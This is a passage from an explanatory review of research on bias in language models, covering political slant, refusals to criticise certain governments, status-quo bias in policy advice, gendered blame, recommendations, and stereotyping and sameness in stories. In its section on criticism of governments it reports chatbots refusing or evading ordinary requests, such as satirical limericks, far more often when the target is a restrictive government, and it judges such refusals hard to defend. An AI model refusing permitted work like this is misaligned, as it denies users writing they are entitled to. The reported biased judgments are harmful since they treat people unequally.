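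The percentages in the table are consistent with 30 questions per model. If so, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek differed by only three answers, which could easily be chance. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for the difference between Gemini and the other five models.

A larger study by the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and their colleague Hall also used 30 questions. They collected answers from 24 models made by eight companies and had Americans judge the political slant. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 people made 180,126 evaluations, comparing pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. Harrison reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, they perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. They rated Google's models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most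 slanted. The Post found the same two companies at the extremes a year later, when it tested newer models and scored them differently.

Both methods can count an accurate answer as slanted. The Decoder points out that some right-leaning positions in the Post's test conflict with scientific consensus or human rights, so an answer that gives both sides isn't always better. When asked whether the United States should conquer new territory, only Gemini offered an argument in favor, saying it could strengthen the economy. People may also rate a true statement as slanted if it helps one party. But Democrats as well as Republicans saw a lean toward Democratic views in nearly all the models.

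It is harder to say why rival companies' models lean the same way. The Decoder suggests that Grok's developers trained it on the same data as other chatbots, or on those chatbots' outputs. If they used the outputs as instruction data, Grok could have picked up the other chatbots' slant. Shared pretraining text could have the same effect, since most of the base models that Ceron and colleagues tested already leaned left. xAI has not published Grok's training data, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

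Company policy also matters. On trans rights, Grok gave an exclusively right-leaning answer that matched the public position of xAI's owner, Elon Musk, and The Decoder takes this as a sign of deliberate intervention. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that, of seven chatbots tested with political quizzes, only Grok had changed significantly as politics in Washington shifted. Neither test shows how xAI made such changes. It could have added instruction data, rewarded different answers or added a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a model before the user's first message.

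Westwood and colleagues found that a simple prompt requesting neutrality reduced the perceived left-leaning slant, particularly among Republicans. Gemini's balance could therefore come from Google's instructions or later training, even if its instruction data is as skewed as other developers'.

Web search can also slant a chatbot's answers, whatever its training data contained, if the chatbot relies on partisan websites. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that the company Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. On elections, 90% of the answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. This combined figure is a poor measure of bias, because nearly 36% of the answers contained a factual error and would have failed for that alone.

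### A middle position in Sweden

*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) adapted IssueBench, the test built from real users' writing requests, for the Swedish election of September 2026. The researchers took 97 policy proposals from online voting guides, which match voters with parties, added ten of their own, and combined them with 77 requests for texts such as essays, speeches and press releases. Each combination had neutral, positive and negative versions, which made 24,717 prompts per model and 148,302 for all six models.

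Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled each text on a five-step scale from wholly in favor to wholly against. For each proposal, the researchers averaged the labels given to a model's texts to get its position, from −2 (against) to 2 (in favor). They then measured how far that position was from the position of each of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties.

For neutral prompts, the table's second column shows the number of proposals on which at least half of a model's texts were wholly in favor, and the third shows the number on which at least half were neutral. The other columns show the model's average distance from four of the parties, ordered from left to right.

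| Model | Wholly in favor | Neutral | Left Party | Social Democrats | Moderates | Sweden Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 31 | 1.72 | 1.48 | 1.60 | 1.72 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 38 | 11 | 1.72 | 1.45 | 1.60 | 1.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 43 | 1.73 | 1.49 | 1.58 | 1.71 |
| Mistral Large | 31 | 22 | 1.71 | 1.45 | 1.59 | 1.74 |
| GPT Chat Latest | 2 | 77 | 1.78 | 1.52 | 1.56 | 1.68 |
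| Grok 4.3 | 50 | 9 | 1.92 | 1.49 | 1.49 | 1.57 |

The Social Democrats, a centre-left party and Sweden's largest, were closest to all six models, though Grok was almost as close to the centre-right Moderates. None of the differences between parties was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The Swedish study therefore placed the models near the middle, unlike the Post, which found a clear lean to the left.

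Swedish politics may be part of the explanation. Bruinsma and colleagues note that Sweden is generally further left than the United States on taxes and welfare, and that the Social Democrats have moved to the right on crime and defense. An answer that sounds like a Democrat's in the United States could be unremarkable in Sweden.

The wording of the prompts may matter at least as much. IssueBench's neutral prompts name a topic, such as capitalism. The neutral Swedish prompts contain a proposal, as in a request for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro. This practically asks for one side, and no model wrote mostly opposing texts about any of the 107 proposals. Because the proposals include both left-wing and right-wing ones, a model that supported all of them would end up in the political middle.

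The five models other than Grok favored two gender proposals that few voters would support together. Their average position was 0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and 0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act, a repeal that the two most conservative parties want.

The distance measure also makes a balanced model hard to place. The parties' positions are −2, −1, 1 or 2, never 0, so a model that wrote perfectly balanced texts would be at distance 1 from a party that always gave mild answers and 2 from a party that always gave strong ones. It would look closest to the party with the mildest answers, whatever their direction. This affects OpenAI's model most, because it was mostly neutral on 77 of the proposals.

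That result for OpenAI is surprising, since the Post rated GPT-5.5 the most one-sided of the six models it tested. The two tests differed in language, questions and type of request, and perhaps in the version of the model, so it isn't clear which of these produced the difference. The results for Grok are more consistent. It was further right than the other models on several Swedish proposals about migration, crime and gender. For example, its position on making health and education staff report undocumented migrants was 1.22, while the others averaged −0.03.

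The researchers' figures may change somewhat, because two people were due to check 540 of Gemini's labels and had not finished when the paper appeared. The researchers also limited each text to 1,024 tokens and kept texts that reached the limit, so an essay cut off before its counterarguments could count as wholly in favor.

In a Danish test described in the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026), models from several companies took positions on statements from Danish voting guides, and their answers were placed on an economic scale and a libertarian–authoritarian scale. This method avoids the one-sided essay requests, but it is less like ordinary use.

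Instruction data could contribute to the Swedish results by teaching models to comply. When the prompt stated a side, the models took it in 83% to 93% of texts for positive prompts and 97% to 99% for negative ones. A model that has learned to supply whatever a request implies may write in favor of a proposal even if it has no political slant. The Swedish study cannot separate this compliance from political slant, or the effect of instruction data from that of the rest of training.

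### Criticism of governments

Political bias can also affect which governments a model will criticize. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) describes a test of ten models from six companies by the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews content decisions on Meta's platforms. In March 2026, the Board's researchers asked the models for protest flyers, satirical limericks, yes-or-no opinions and texts about violence against those in power. Each request named one of four targets, such as a president or the government as a whole, in one of ten places.

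Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively punish criticism of the authorities. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States either have no laws against such criticism or rarely enforce them. The researchers made each request five times and obtained 13,524 answers.

On average, the models refused 14% of requests for flyers and limericks about the five permissive governments and 34% of those about the five restrictive ones. These rates include evasions, such as a limerick with no criticism. According to the Associated Press' *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026), Claude would write a pamphlet against Donald Trump or King Charles, but not against China's leader, Thailand's king or Saudi Arabia's crown prince.

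Refusal rates for yes-or-no opinions did not differ significantly. When the models answered, they were more likely to recommend supporting a permissive government and to advise against protesting a restrictive one. Their stated reason for advising against protest was often the danger to the user and seldom any merit of the government.

Some of this caution may be justified. The flyer request mentioned a protest in the country concerned, so a user in Thailand could have gone to prison for handing out the flyer. A warning would address that risk better than a refusal, but the difference isn't purely favoritism toward the king. The limerick request mentioned no protest, so refusing it is harder to defend. The headline figures combine the two requests.

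The Oversight Board could not determine the cause, and the models' own explanations are little help. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy. Other models cited a general rule against criticizing named leaders, then criticized Trump or King Charles without mentioning that rule. The cloud providers' optional content filters were not responsible, because the researchers had turned them off, but a company can also train a policy into the model itself.

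Instruction data is a plausible source of the tendency to refuse, because a chat model learns when to decline a request through examples and rewards. Those examples need not have mentioned Thailand. A model might learn to decline any request that could get someone into legal trouble, and use what it learned about each country's laws in pretraining to identify such requests. The bias would then come from both stages of training together.

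Government propaganda in the training text is another possible explanation. A study published in *Nature* in May 2026 found that models built in the United States are vulnerable to foreign controls when developers train them on non-English text that governments have influenced. The Associated Press reports that ChatGPT said in English that China is not generally considered a democracy, but said in Chinese that the answer depends on the definition. This explanation fits the Oversight Board's results less well because its researchers wrote all their requests in English.

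### Existing and new policies

Some biases in advice are not partisan, such as a bias toward the status quo. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes a study in which Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo presented the same policy either as new or as already in force. In one example, a political staffer asks whether to make wind turbines pause while birds migrate, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1%. The chatbot recommends against it. When the pause is already policy and the staffer asks whether to repeal it, the same chatbot recommends keeping it.

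The researchers wrote 24 scenarios covering animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedoms and equality. They varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100% in one-point steps, and presented each case once as a new policy and once as an existing one. This produced 4,800 prompts per model and 28,800 answers from six chatbots. Another model classified each answer as for the policy, against it or unclear, and one of the researchers checked a sample.

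The chatbots supported the policy about 70% of the time when it already existed and about 34% when it was new. The study also puts the odds of support at 7.5 times as high for existing policies. The odds are the chance of support divided by the chance of no support, so the two percentages give

$$\frac{0.70/0.30}{0.34/0.66} \approx 4.5$$

The larger figure probably comes from a statistical model that compares the two versions of each scenario. Combining scenarios that nearly always get a yes with others that nearly always get a no tends to shrink an odds ratio. Either way, the effect is clearer from the percentages, which show that support roughly halves when the policy is new.

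Some preference for existing policies is reasonable, because repeal has drawbacks and the prompt may omit good reasons for the policy. But this hardly justifies so large a difference when the stated trade-off is the only information given about the policy. The chatbots may also have been biased against recommending action, since keeping a policy required none. Researchers could distinguish this bias from a preference for existing policies by asking about a policy that would lapse unless someone renewed it.

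The bias varied little between chatbots, with differences between them accounting for only 6.2% of the variation. Two newer models from 2026 showed the same pattern, so a shared cause seems likely. People show the same bias, so models could learn it from almost any large collection of human writing.

Instruction data might strengthen status-quo bias by rewarding caution, which OpenAI suspected was why InstructGPT hedged when asked about firing a cannonball at a pumpkin. In 2023, Itzhak and colleagues found that instruction tuning strengthened some human-like errors of judgment, but status-quo bias was not among the three they compared before and after tuning. The Waterloo study tested only finished chatbots, so it cannot show which stage of training was responsible.

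### Blame for the same conduct

People also ask chat models whether they have behaved badly. Si, Wang and colleagues (2026) created GAMA-Bench in *Harsher on Male?* to test whether the answer depends on the user's gender. In its 1,298 scenarios, the user describes a conflict in which they acted unreasonably. In one, the user runs a small beekeeping project with a partner and has spent the money for the bees' winter sugar on something else. The user is a woman with a boyfriend in one version and a man with a girlfriend in the other.

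Several models wrote the scenarios without specifying anyone's gender. A different model then checked each scenario for hints of gender, and the researchers added the genders last. About half of the benchmark's ten topics concern close relationships, and the rest concern public disputes, such as a colleague taking credit for someone's work.

Gemini 3 Pro scored ten models' answers on six measures, including the number of punitive words, the space given to empathy with the user, and whether the answer blamed only the user. The table gives the percentage of answers that blamed only the user.

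| Model | Relationship, man | Relationship, woman | Public dispute, man | Public dispute, woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.2 | 67.9 | 78.2 | 75.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.2 | 62.6 | 79.7 | 70.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.9 | 66.9 | 62.2 | 51.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.9 | 66.6 | 61.4 | 51.0 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 76.7 | 39.3 | 70.9 | 68.2 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 55.7 | 36.7 | 51.7 | 46.5 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 38.7 | 63.8 | 54.5 |
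| Qwen 3.5 | 88.2 | 70.2 | 67.3 | 62.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 85.2 | 61.0 | 71.4 | 66.1 |
| Kimi 2.5 | 95.7 | 88.2 | 84.3 | 82.5 |

Every model blamed men more often in both kinds of conflict. The average gap was 23 percentage points in relationships and 6 in public disputes. In relationship conflicts, answers to men also contained 3.3 more punitive words and devoted 9 percentage points less of their text to empathy.

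The gap in full blame was smallest for minor violence, at 19 points, and largest for invasions of privacy, at 26. This pattern does not fit well with the argument that a harsher answer to a man is justified because men's aggression toward their partners is more dangerous on average.

The scores depend partly on the judge. An answer that mentions "your girlfriend" reveals that the user is probably a man, and Gemini might read the same criticism as harsher when it is aimed at a man. GPT-5.4 agreed with Gemini on which gender fared worse in 97.5% of comparisons, but it could have the same bias. Three human annotators, who did not see the original prompts, compared 200 pairs of answers. Their majority verdict matched Gemini's for 76% to 83% of the pairs, depending on the measure.

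A more serious problem is that the relationship scenarios change two people's genders at once. When the user becomes a man, the wronged partner becomes a woman, so the models may be reacting to either change. In the public disputes, only the user's gender changes.

*Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution* (Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2026) used 11,270 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. GPT-4o wrote four versions of each post, one for each combination of the writer's and the other person's gender. Four models then decided whether the writer was to blame.

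The models were less likely to blame the writer of a post if the writer was a woman, with odds 9% to 52% lower than for a man, depending on the model. The other person's gender mattered much more. The odds that a model blamed the writer were 2.7 to 9.2 times as high when the other person was a woman as when that person was a man. In one post, the writer had refused to move near a partner's university because of the cost. Three of the four models blamed a male writer if the partner was his girlfriend but excused him if the partner was his boyfriend.

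That example also changes a same-sex couple into a heterosexual one, which might itself have affected the verdict. But if models were generally more lenient toward same-sex couples, the effect of the other person's gender would depend on the writer's gender, and Sharma and colleagues found no significant sign of this.

The odds ratios make the bias sound more common than it is. Changing a gender altered only 5% to 19% of verdicts, and 64% to 73% of the altered verdicts favored women. The odds ratios are large partly because the models seldom blamed the writer. Still, the study suggests that much of the gap in GAMA-Bench's relationship scenarios may come from harsher judgment of conduct that affects a woman, and only part of it from leniency toward women who misbehave.

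GAMA-Bench provides some evidence about where in training the bias arises. Si and colleagues tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen 3 4B. In relationship conflicts, the base model put all the blame on 19.3% of men and 11.8% of women. The tuned model did so for 48.9% of men and 23.3% of women, so the gap grew from 7.5 to 25.6 points. In public disputes, the gap grew only from 9.9 to 12.9 points.

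Post-training therefore seems to have amplified an existing bias. The comparison covers one small model and cannot separate the effect of instruction data from that of preference tuning. The base model also gave fewer of the direct verdicts that the benchmark measures. Tuning may have made the model state more openly who was to blame, much as Alpaca's data may have led Llama 2 to state political opinions more directly.

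### Films, pay and products

For recommendations, researchers need a way to compare whole lists. Zhang and colleagues' test of music and film recommendations, called FaiRLLM, measures how similar each group's lists are to the neutral ones, which the model gives to users who disclose nothing personal. The simplest measure of similarity is the number of titles on both lists divided by the number of different titles on the two lists combined:

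$$J = \frac{|R \cap R_a|}{|R \cup R_a|}$$

Here R is the neutral list and Rₐ is the list for group a. If each list has 20 films and one group's list shares 15 with the neutral list, the two contain 25 different films and the similarity is 15/25, or 0.60. If another group's list shares only ten, the similarity is 10/30, or 0.33. The test averages these scores over many singers or directors, then subtracts the lowest group's average from the highest. If 0.60 and 0.33 were the highest and lowest averages, the result would be 0.27. A result of 0 would mean that the neutral list is equally similar to every group's list. Other versions of the measure also consider the order of the titles.

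ChatGPT was unfair by this standard for some of the eight personal characteristics that Zhang and colleagues tested. The scores measure how closely each group's recommendations resemble the default ones, not whether they are worse. A group with a low score might have received excellent films from its own country, or clichés. Pretraining is an obvious possible source, because the web contains far more discussion of some countries' films than others'. Instruction data might also contribute if its example lists mostly name American films, but OpenAI has not published the instruction data for ChatGPT.

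Advice on pay is easier to judge because it usually contains a number. If two users have the same job, experience and city, a model should not tell one to request a lower salary because she is a woman. There is evidence that training data can cause this kind of bias. In Li and colleagues' experiments, training on model-written biographies shifted Llama's salary recommendations in favor of men and GPT-4o mini's in favor of women.

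However, Li and colleagues asked for salaries for people described in biographies. A user who wants advice may reveal much less, and a first name alone may have little effect. In OpenAI's own comparison of answers to users with men's and women's names, harmful stereotypes were rare on most tasks.

It can be reasonable for a model to suggest different jobs to different groups. A user's nationality may determine where they can work without a visa, so a model could sensibly suggest different jobs to a Canadian and an Indian who both want to work in Toronto. But if their qualifications were the same, this would not justify suggesting cleaning to one and accountancy to the other. A fair test would therefore have to state each user's qualifications and right to work.

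Bias is also hard to distinguish from good advice in product recommendations. The Waterloo researchers also asked chatbots about cars, recipes and home heating. ScholarPeer reports that the chatbots were 4.1 times as likely to suggest an electric car to a user whose old car was electric, a result the researchers call tentative. This may be status-quo bias or simply good advice, since someone who has owned an electric car probably has a charger and knows whether electric cars suit them. The chatbots suggested vegetarian or vegan dishes in 40% of recipe answers and heat pumps in 21% of heating answers, with no strong sign of status-quo bias in either.

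The best-known brand of car or laptop may be the best, so a chatbot that favors it isn't necessarily biased. The model could have learned this preference from pretraining text, examples in its instruction data, or a rule set by its developer. A chatbot that searches the web before answering may also favor the brands that reviewers write about most, so researchers would need to turn off web search before attributing the preference to training.

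## What biases appear in stories and other creative writing?

Women are no longer scarce in stories by chat models, but the models still describe male and female characters differently. Models from 2023 gave most leading roles to characters with White-sounding names. Tuned models write less varied stories than base models do, and models from different companies often produce the same ideas. One set of experiments showed that instruction data can cause this loss of variety. For most of the other findings, instruction data is only a plausible cause, because the researchers tested finished models.

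### Stereotypes before instruction tuning

In *Gender and Representation Bias in GPT-3 Generated Stories*, Lucy and Bamman (2021) had GPT-3, a base model, continue sentences about 2,154 main characters from 402 contemporary books of English fiction, then compared the stories with the books' own text. Men outnumbered women in both. Women appeared more in passages about family, emotions and the body, and men in passages about politics, war, sports and crime. These differences in GPT-3's stories correlated with those in the books at 0.84.

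Some of the opening sentences didn't reveal the character's gender, so GPT-3 sometimes made the same character a woman in one story and a man in another. In these 7,334 paired stories, the differences shrank but did not disappear. For example, the share of text about family was still higher in stories about women, but the gap fell from 1.4 percentage points to 0.7.

GPT-3 had no instruction tuning, so instruction data cannot have caused these stereotypes. Later training could weaken, preserve or replace them.

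### Who appears

*Laissez-Faire Harms* (Shieh, Vassel and colleagues, 2024) collected 500,000 very short stories from ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2. The 100 prompts were about Americans at school, at work and in relationships, and none specified race or gender. The researchers estimated characters' race from their first names, mainly using the records of 27 million Florida voters. For instance, about 72% of the voters named Maria were Latino, so each Maria in the stories counted as 0.72 of a Latino character.

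Half of the prompts gave no character power over another. In the responses to these prompts, 71% to 84% of the characters were White, depending on the model and the setting, compared with about 59% of Americans. Women made up a slightly larger share of the characters than of the population. Fewer than 3% of the romances involved a couple other than a man and a woman.

The other prompts had a stronger and a weaker character, such as a star student who mentors a struggling one. The table shows how often the five models together gave some common names to each role in the school stories.

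| Name | Star student | Struggling student |
|---|---|---|
| Sarah | 10,925 | 5,939 |
| John | 5,239 | 3,005 |
| Maria | 364 | 13,580 |
| Juan | 12 | 2,213 |
| Jamal | 40 | 211 |
| Ahmed | 0 | 134 |
| Amari | 1,251 | 2 |
| Priya | 52 | 21 |

Only PaLM 2 cast Amari and Priya as star students. In one of Claude's stories, John, the best student in Spanish class, tutors Maria, a native Spanish speaker who has just moved from Mexico.

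These results also show how a lack of variety can make a stereotype worse. The models wrote 75,000 school stories about a stronger and a weaker student, and a struggling student named Maria appeared in about 18% of them. If the models had used a wider range of names, no single name would have been so closely associated with struggling.

The wording of the prompts may explain part of the pattern. A typical prompt was for a story about "an American star student who mentors a struggling student", which describes only the star as American. A model could infer that the other student is foreign. But that wouldn't explain why the American was named John so much more often than Juan.

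Newer models seem to have improved more on gender than on ethnicity. *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* (2025) examines stories about 25 occupations written by models including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It reports a gap of about 2% between men and women, and gaps of more than 10% between ethnic groups.

### How characters are portrayed

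Stories can include equal numbers of men and women and still treat them differently. In *Once Upon a Bias*, Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026) had 16 models write bedtime stories of 100 to 200 words for a daughter or a son. The models came from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Gemma, GPT and Claude families. Apart from the child's gender, the prompts varied only the storyteller (such as a grandmother or an older brother) and the family's country of origin. Removing refusals and failed outputs left 62,873 stories.

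They then used psychologists' word lists to count several kinds of words. Agency words are about acting and achieving, and communion words are about caring and belonging. The table shows how much more or less often each kind appeared in stories for sons, after adjusting for the model, country and storyteller.

| Kind of word | Stories for sons compared with daughters |
|---|---|
| Assertiveness | +18.9% |
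| Ability | +13.0% |
| Agency | +8.5% |
| Morality | +1.7% |
| Family | −3.7% |
| Communion | −6.7% |
| Sociability | −14.4% |

A parent would probably not notice this in a single story, since a son's story contained about 6.5 agency words on average and a daughter's about 6.0. But in all 15 models that produced enough usable stories, sons' stories favored agency over communion more than daughters' did, although the difference for Mistral 7B was small enough to be chance. The counts also cover every character, so a daughter's story might score higher on communion because of a kind grandmother rather than a gentle heroine.

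A smaller test gave similar results. In *He's tinkering in his shed while she cries in the kitchen*, an opinion article for the South African news site Daily Maverick, McKenna and Tshuma (2026) describe a test of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot using 112 story prompts. The stories associated men with plans and ambitions, and women with emotions, relationships and caring roles. McKenna and Tshuma attribute this to the models' training text. That is plausible, but stories from finished chatbots cannot establish the cause, and 112 prompts are too few to compare the four products reliably.

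Human writers use these stereotypes too. *The GPT-WritingPrompts Dataset* (2024) compares GPT-3.5's stories with those Reddit users wrote from the same prompts. Both sets of stories associated female leads more with appearance and less with intellect than they did male leads. A model could therefore have learned the stereotype from novels in pretraining, from stories in its instruction data, or from both.

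Instruction data can change how a model portrays people, as it did in Li and colleagues' experiments with Llama's stories about characters with Arabic names.

### When a correction becomes a new pattern

Removing insults leaves many stereotypes in place because they are compliments. Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023), in *Marked Personas*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write 2,700 descriptions of imaginary people from 15 groups, each defined by gender and by race or ethnicity. To find the words that set a group apart, they compared its descriptions with those of White people and of men. A word counted as distinctive of Black women only if it was significantly more common in their descriptions than in those of both comparison groups.

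None of the words that most distinguished the models' descriptions of each group was negative. The words for Black women included "strength" and "resilience", and those for Asian women included "petite" and "delicate". The words for White people mostly described skin, hair and eyes. People given the same kind of prompt used fewer stereotypical words overall to describe Black people, but some of those words were insulting. The models used only flattering stereotypical words, such as "tall" and "athletic".

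The pattern also appeared in fiction. Cheng and colleagues collected 30 stories about each group and found that phrases such as "determined" and "worked hard" distinguished stories about minority characters, especially women. One determined heroine is fine, but if nearly every Black heroine is determined and has hardships to overcome, the stories rarely portray Black women as lazy, funny or bored.

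Some words looked like attempts to reverse a stereotype. In GPT-3.5's descriptions, "independent" was a distinguishing word only for women, and "leader" and "powerful" only for Black people. Mentioning independence only when the character is a woman suggests that independent women are unusual.

Training could produce such patterns because people usually judge responses one at a time. OpenAI's published rating criteria included whether a response "denigrates a protected class", and a story about a resilient Black woman would pass that check every time. OpenAI had not disclosed its methods for reducing bias, so Cheng and colleagues could not tell whether the flattering stereotypes came from such criteria, the underlying text or something else.

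A set of stories can be biased even if no single story is objectionable. Suppose 100 people each write a story about a surgeon for an instruction dataset, and each avoids the stereotype by making the surgeon a woman. A model trained on these stories would learn to write surgeons as women. Preference tuning could then exaggerate this pattern, as it can any other majority in the data.

Several studies have found women over-represented in certain roles. *Neutrality Bites* (2026) describes a study by Spillner in which ChatGPT's stories had too many women in fields dominated by women and in some dominated by men. In the 2025 study of 25 occupations, the researchers tried to correct bias using the models' own explanations. With the correction, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about equal numbers of men and women in 84% of occupations, while GPT-4 Turbo over-represented women in 68% and men in none. Some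 of those imbalances may have been tiny, since only an exact split of 12 women and 12 men counted as equal.

Small changes in the request can also reverse a result. *Experimental Narratives* (2023) reports that a quarter of GPT-4's roughly 40 stories based on the Pygmalion myth, in which a sculptor falls in love with his statue, featured a same-sex relationship. The sample is small, but the share is far above the 3% limit in the much larger study by Shieh and colleagues, which also included GPT-4.

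The best evidence on when in training the number of female characters rises comes from Gadhia and colleagues' study of Olmo 3, in which the largest increase occurred during supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Whether such a rise counts as over-correction depends on the standard used. If half of a model's fictional engineers are women, the sexes are equally represented, but the proportion doesn't match the actual engineering workforce in most countries.

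### How alike the stories are

Stories can have a fair mix of characters and still reuse the same few plots. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests from real conversations and reported detailed results for 25. Each model answered each request 50 times, and the researchers measured how similar the answers were using the cosine between their embeddings.

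When a model gave several answers to the same request, their average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79% of model-request combinations. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair of models, while answers to unrelated requests scored 0.1 to 0.2. Models also shared exact phrases, such as "Elevate your iPhone with our", which both DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o wrote when asked to advertise a line of phone cases.

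However, unrelated answers are a weak comparison, since any two replies to the same request share a topic and a format. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues reanalyzed answers from 43 of the original models in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) and found that two answers to the same request typically scored 0.70 to 0.72 for similarity even when they expressed different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some sameness remains, but less than the comparison with unrelated answers suggests.

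The two teams also disagree about the best-known example, metaphors about time. The answers Jiang and colleagues collected seemed to form two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label the comparisons directly. In the original models' answers, 90% used the river, 3% used weaving, and the rest used dozens of rarer ideas. In answers from 15 newer models, 81% used the river. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tested.

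People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so human answers might be just as repetitive. Neither team has human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some online, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

The original study did not test why different companies' models resemble each other. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the models may share data or have been trained on other models' output, which would make instruction data a plausible cause.

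### Larger models, narrower stories

Comparing a model with its own base version avoids the need for human stories. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, did this for Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each model wrote stories beginning "Once upon a time". A language model then gave each story a one-word label for each of eight features, including the main character's name, the location and the genre. For each feature, the researchers calculated the entropy of the labels:

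$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Here pᵢ is the share of stories with label i. If half of the stories take place in a forest and half in a village, the entropy is 0.69. If 90% take place in a forest, it is 0.33, and if all of them do, it is 0. The final score is the average over the eight features.

Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but their instruction-tuned versions became less varied with size, so the gap in variety between base and tuned models grew. This is surprising because a larger model has learned more places, names and plots.

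Springer and colleagues suggest that larger models match their instruction data more closely, including its narrow range of content. As in the dinner example, a model that fits its data better reproduces the proportions in that data more closely, even when they are lopsided.

The released versions of Qwen and Llama had also been through other kinds of post-training, so comparing them with their base models cannot isolate the effect of the instruction data. In the researchers' own SFT experiments, which do isolate it, answers became less varied as the number of training examples increased. This shows that the instruction data caused the loss of variety in those models. As with Olmo 3, though, some of the lost variety was only poor or off-topic writing.

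### Suggestions that change how people write

Models can also make people's own writing more alike. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about a favorite food, celebrity and festival, and to email a boss asking for leave. People could choose their content and style, though none of the tasks was fiction. As they typed, 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans, chosen at random, got suggestions from GPT-4o that they could accept or ignore.

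Suggestions raised the average similarity between an Indian's text and an American's on the same topic from 0.48 to 0.54, an increase of 0.44 standard deviations. Most of the change seems to have been in the Indians' texts. Suggestions brought them 0.22 standard deviations closer to those of unaided Americans, and brought Americans' texts 0.12 standard deviations closer to those of unaided Indians.

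The suggestions changed more than the choice of topic. The emails had no reason to mention food or festivals, yet software trained to tell the two groups' emails apart was right 83% of the time when the writers had no suggestions and 60% of the time when they did. In the essays, unaided writers described the goddess and the rituals of Diwali, while those with suggestions tended to describe sweets, gifts and family gatherings. GPT-4o's first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for a favorite food and Christmas for a festival.

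The results are less certain than their very small p-values suggest. The researchers compared every Indian text with every American text on the same topic, so they got 2,784 comparisons from only 53 unaided writers, and these comparisons are not independent. They also did not test whether the difference between 0.22 and 0.12 could be due to chance.

GPT-4o adapted once a writer had typed something clearly Indian, so it could draw on some information about Indian culture but did not do so by default. Instruction data full of American examples could have caused that default, and so could pretraining text. OpenAI has not published enough about GPT-4o's training to tell.

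### Preferences and requests for variety

A reader who wants only one story may not mind that tuned models' stories are similar. Readers may even prefer the kind of story these models write. In Karouzos and colleagues' study, a language model acting as judge nearly always chose such stories over the base model's, but possibly for their competence rather than their sameness. A fairer test would have people choose between a varied set and a uniform set of equally good stories.

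People's tastes also differ. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people compare each of 500 pairs of answers to open-ended requests, and the raters often disagreed about which was better. Reward models' scores matched people's average ratings less well when the answers were of similar quality. Training on such scores could push a model toward one answer when people like several equally.

Adding personality traits to a request for a children's story reduced gender bias compared with a neutral request, according to *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* (2025), which covers about 150,000 stories by five models. Bias fell even when the traits were stereotypical, although combinations of stereotypically male traits could increase it.

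Asking a model for variety helps only somewhat. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their request for a metaphor, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. Under the most effective rewordings, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. Springer and colleagues asked for several different stories at once, which increased variety, but the tuned models' stories were still less varied than those of their base versions.

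Requests also help only if users know what is missing and have a way to ask for it. The Indian writers in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment could reject Christmas when GPT-4o suggested it, but they could not tell the model to stop treating them as American.

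## What has been found in teaching, hiring and health care?

Language models often change their explanations, feedback and advice when a prompt mentions a student's income, race, disability or first language. In one test, two models also gave essays lower marks for informal or non-native English, but seldom did so for maths answers or programs. Studies of hiring and health care have found similar differences, though not on every task. Qin and colleagues thought biased answers would be intolerable in education, but most of the evidence on bias in that field comes from simulations. None of the education studies measured whether biased output made real students learn less, and only one changed a model's instruction data to see how its bias would change.

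### Explanations pitched to a student

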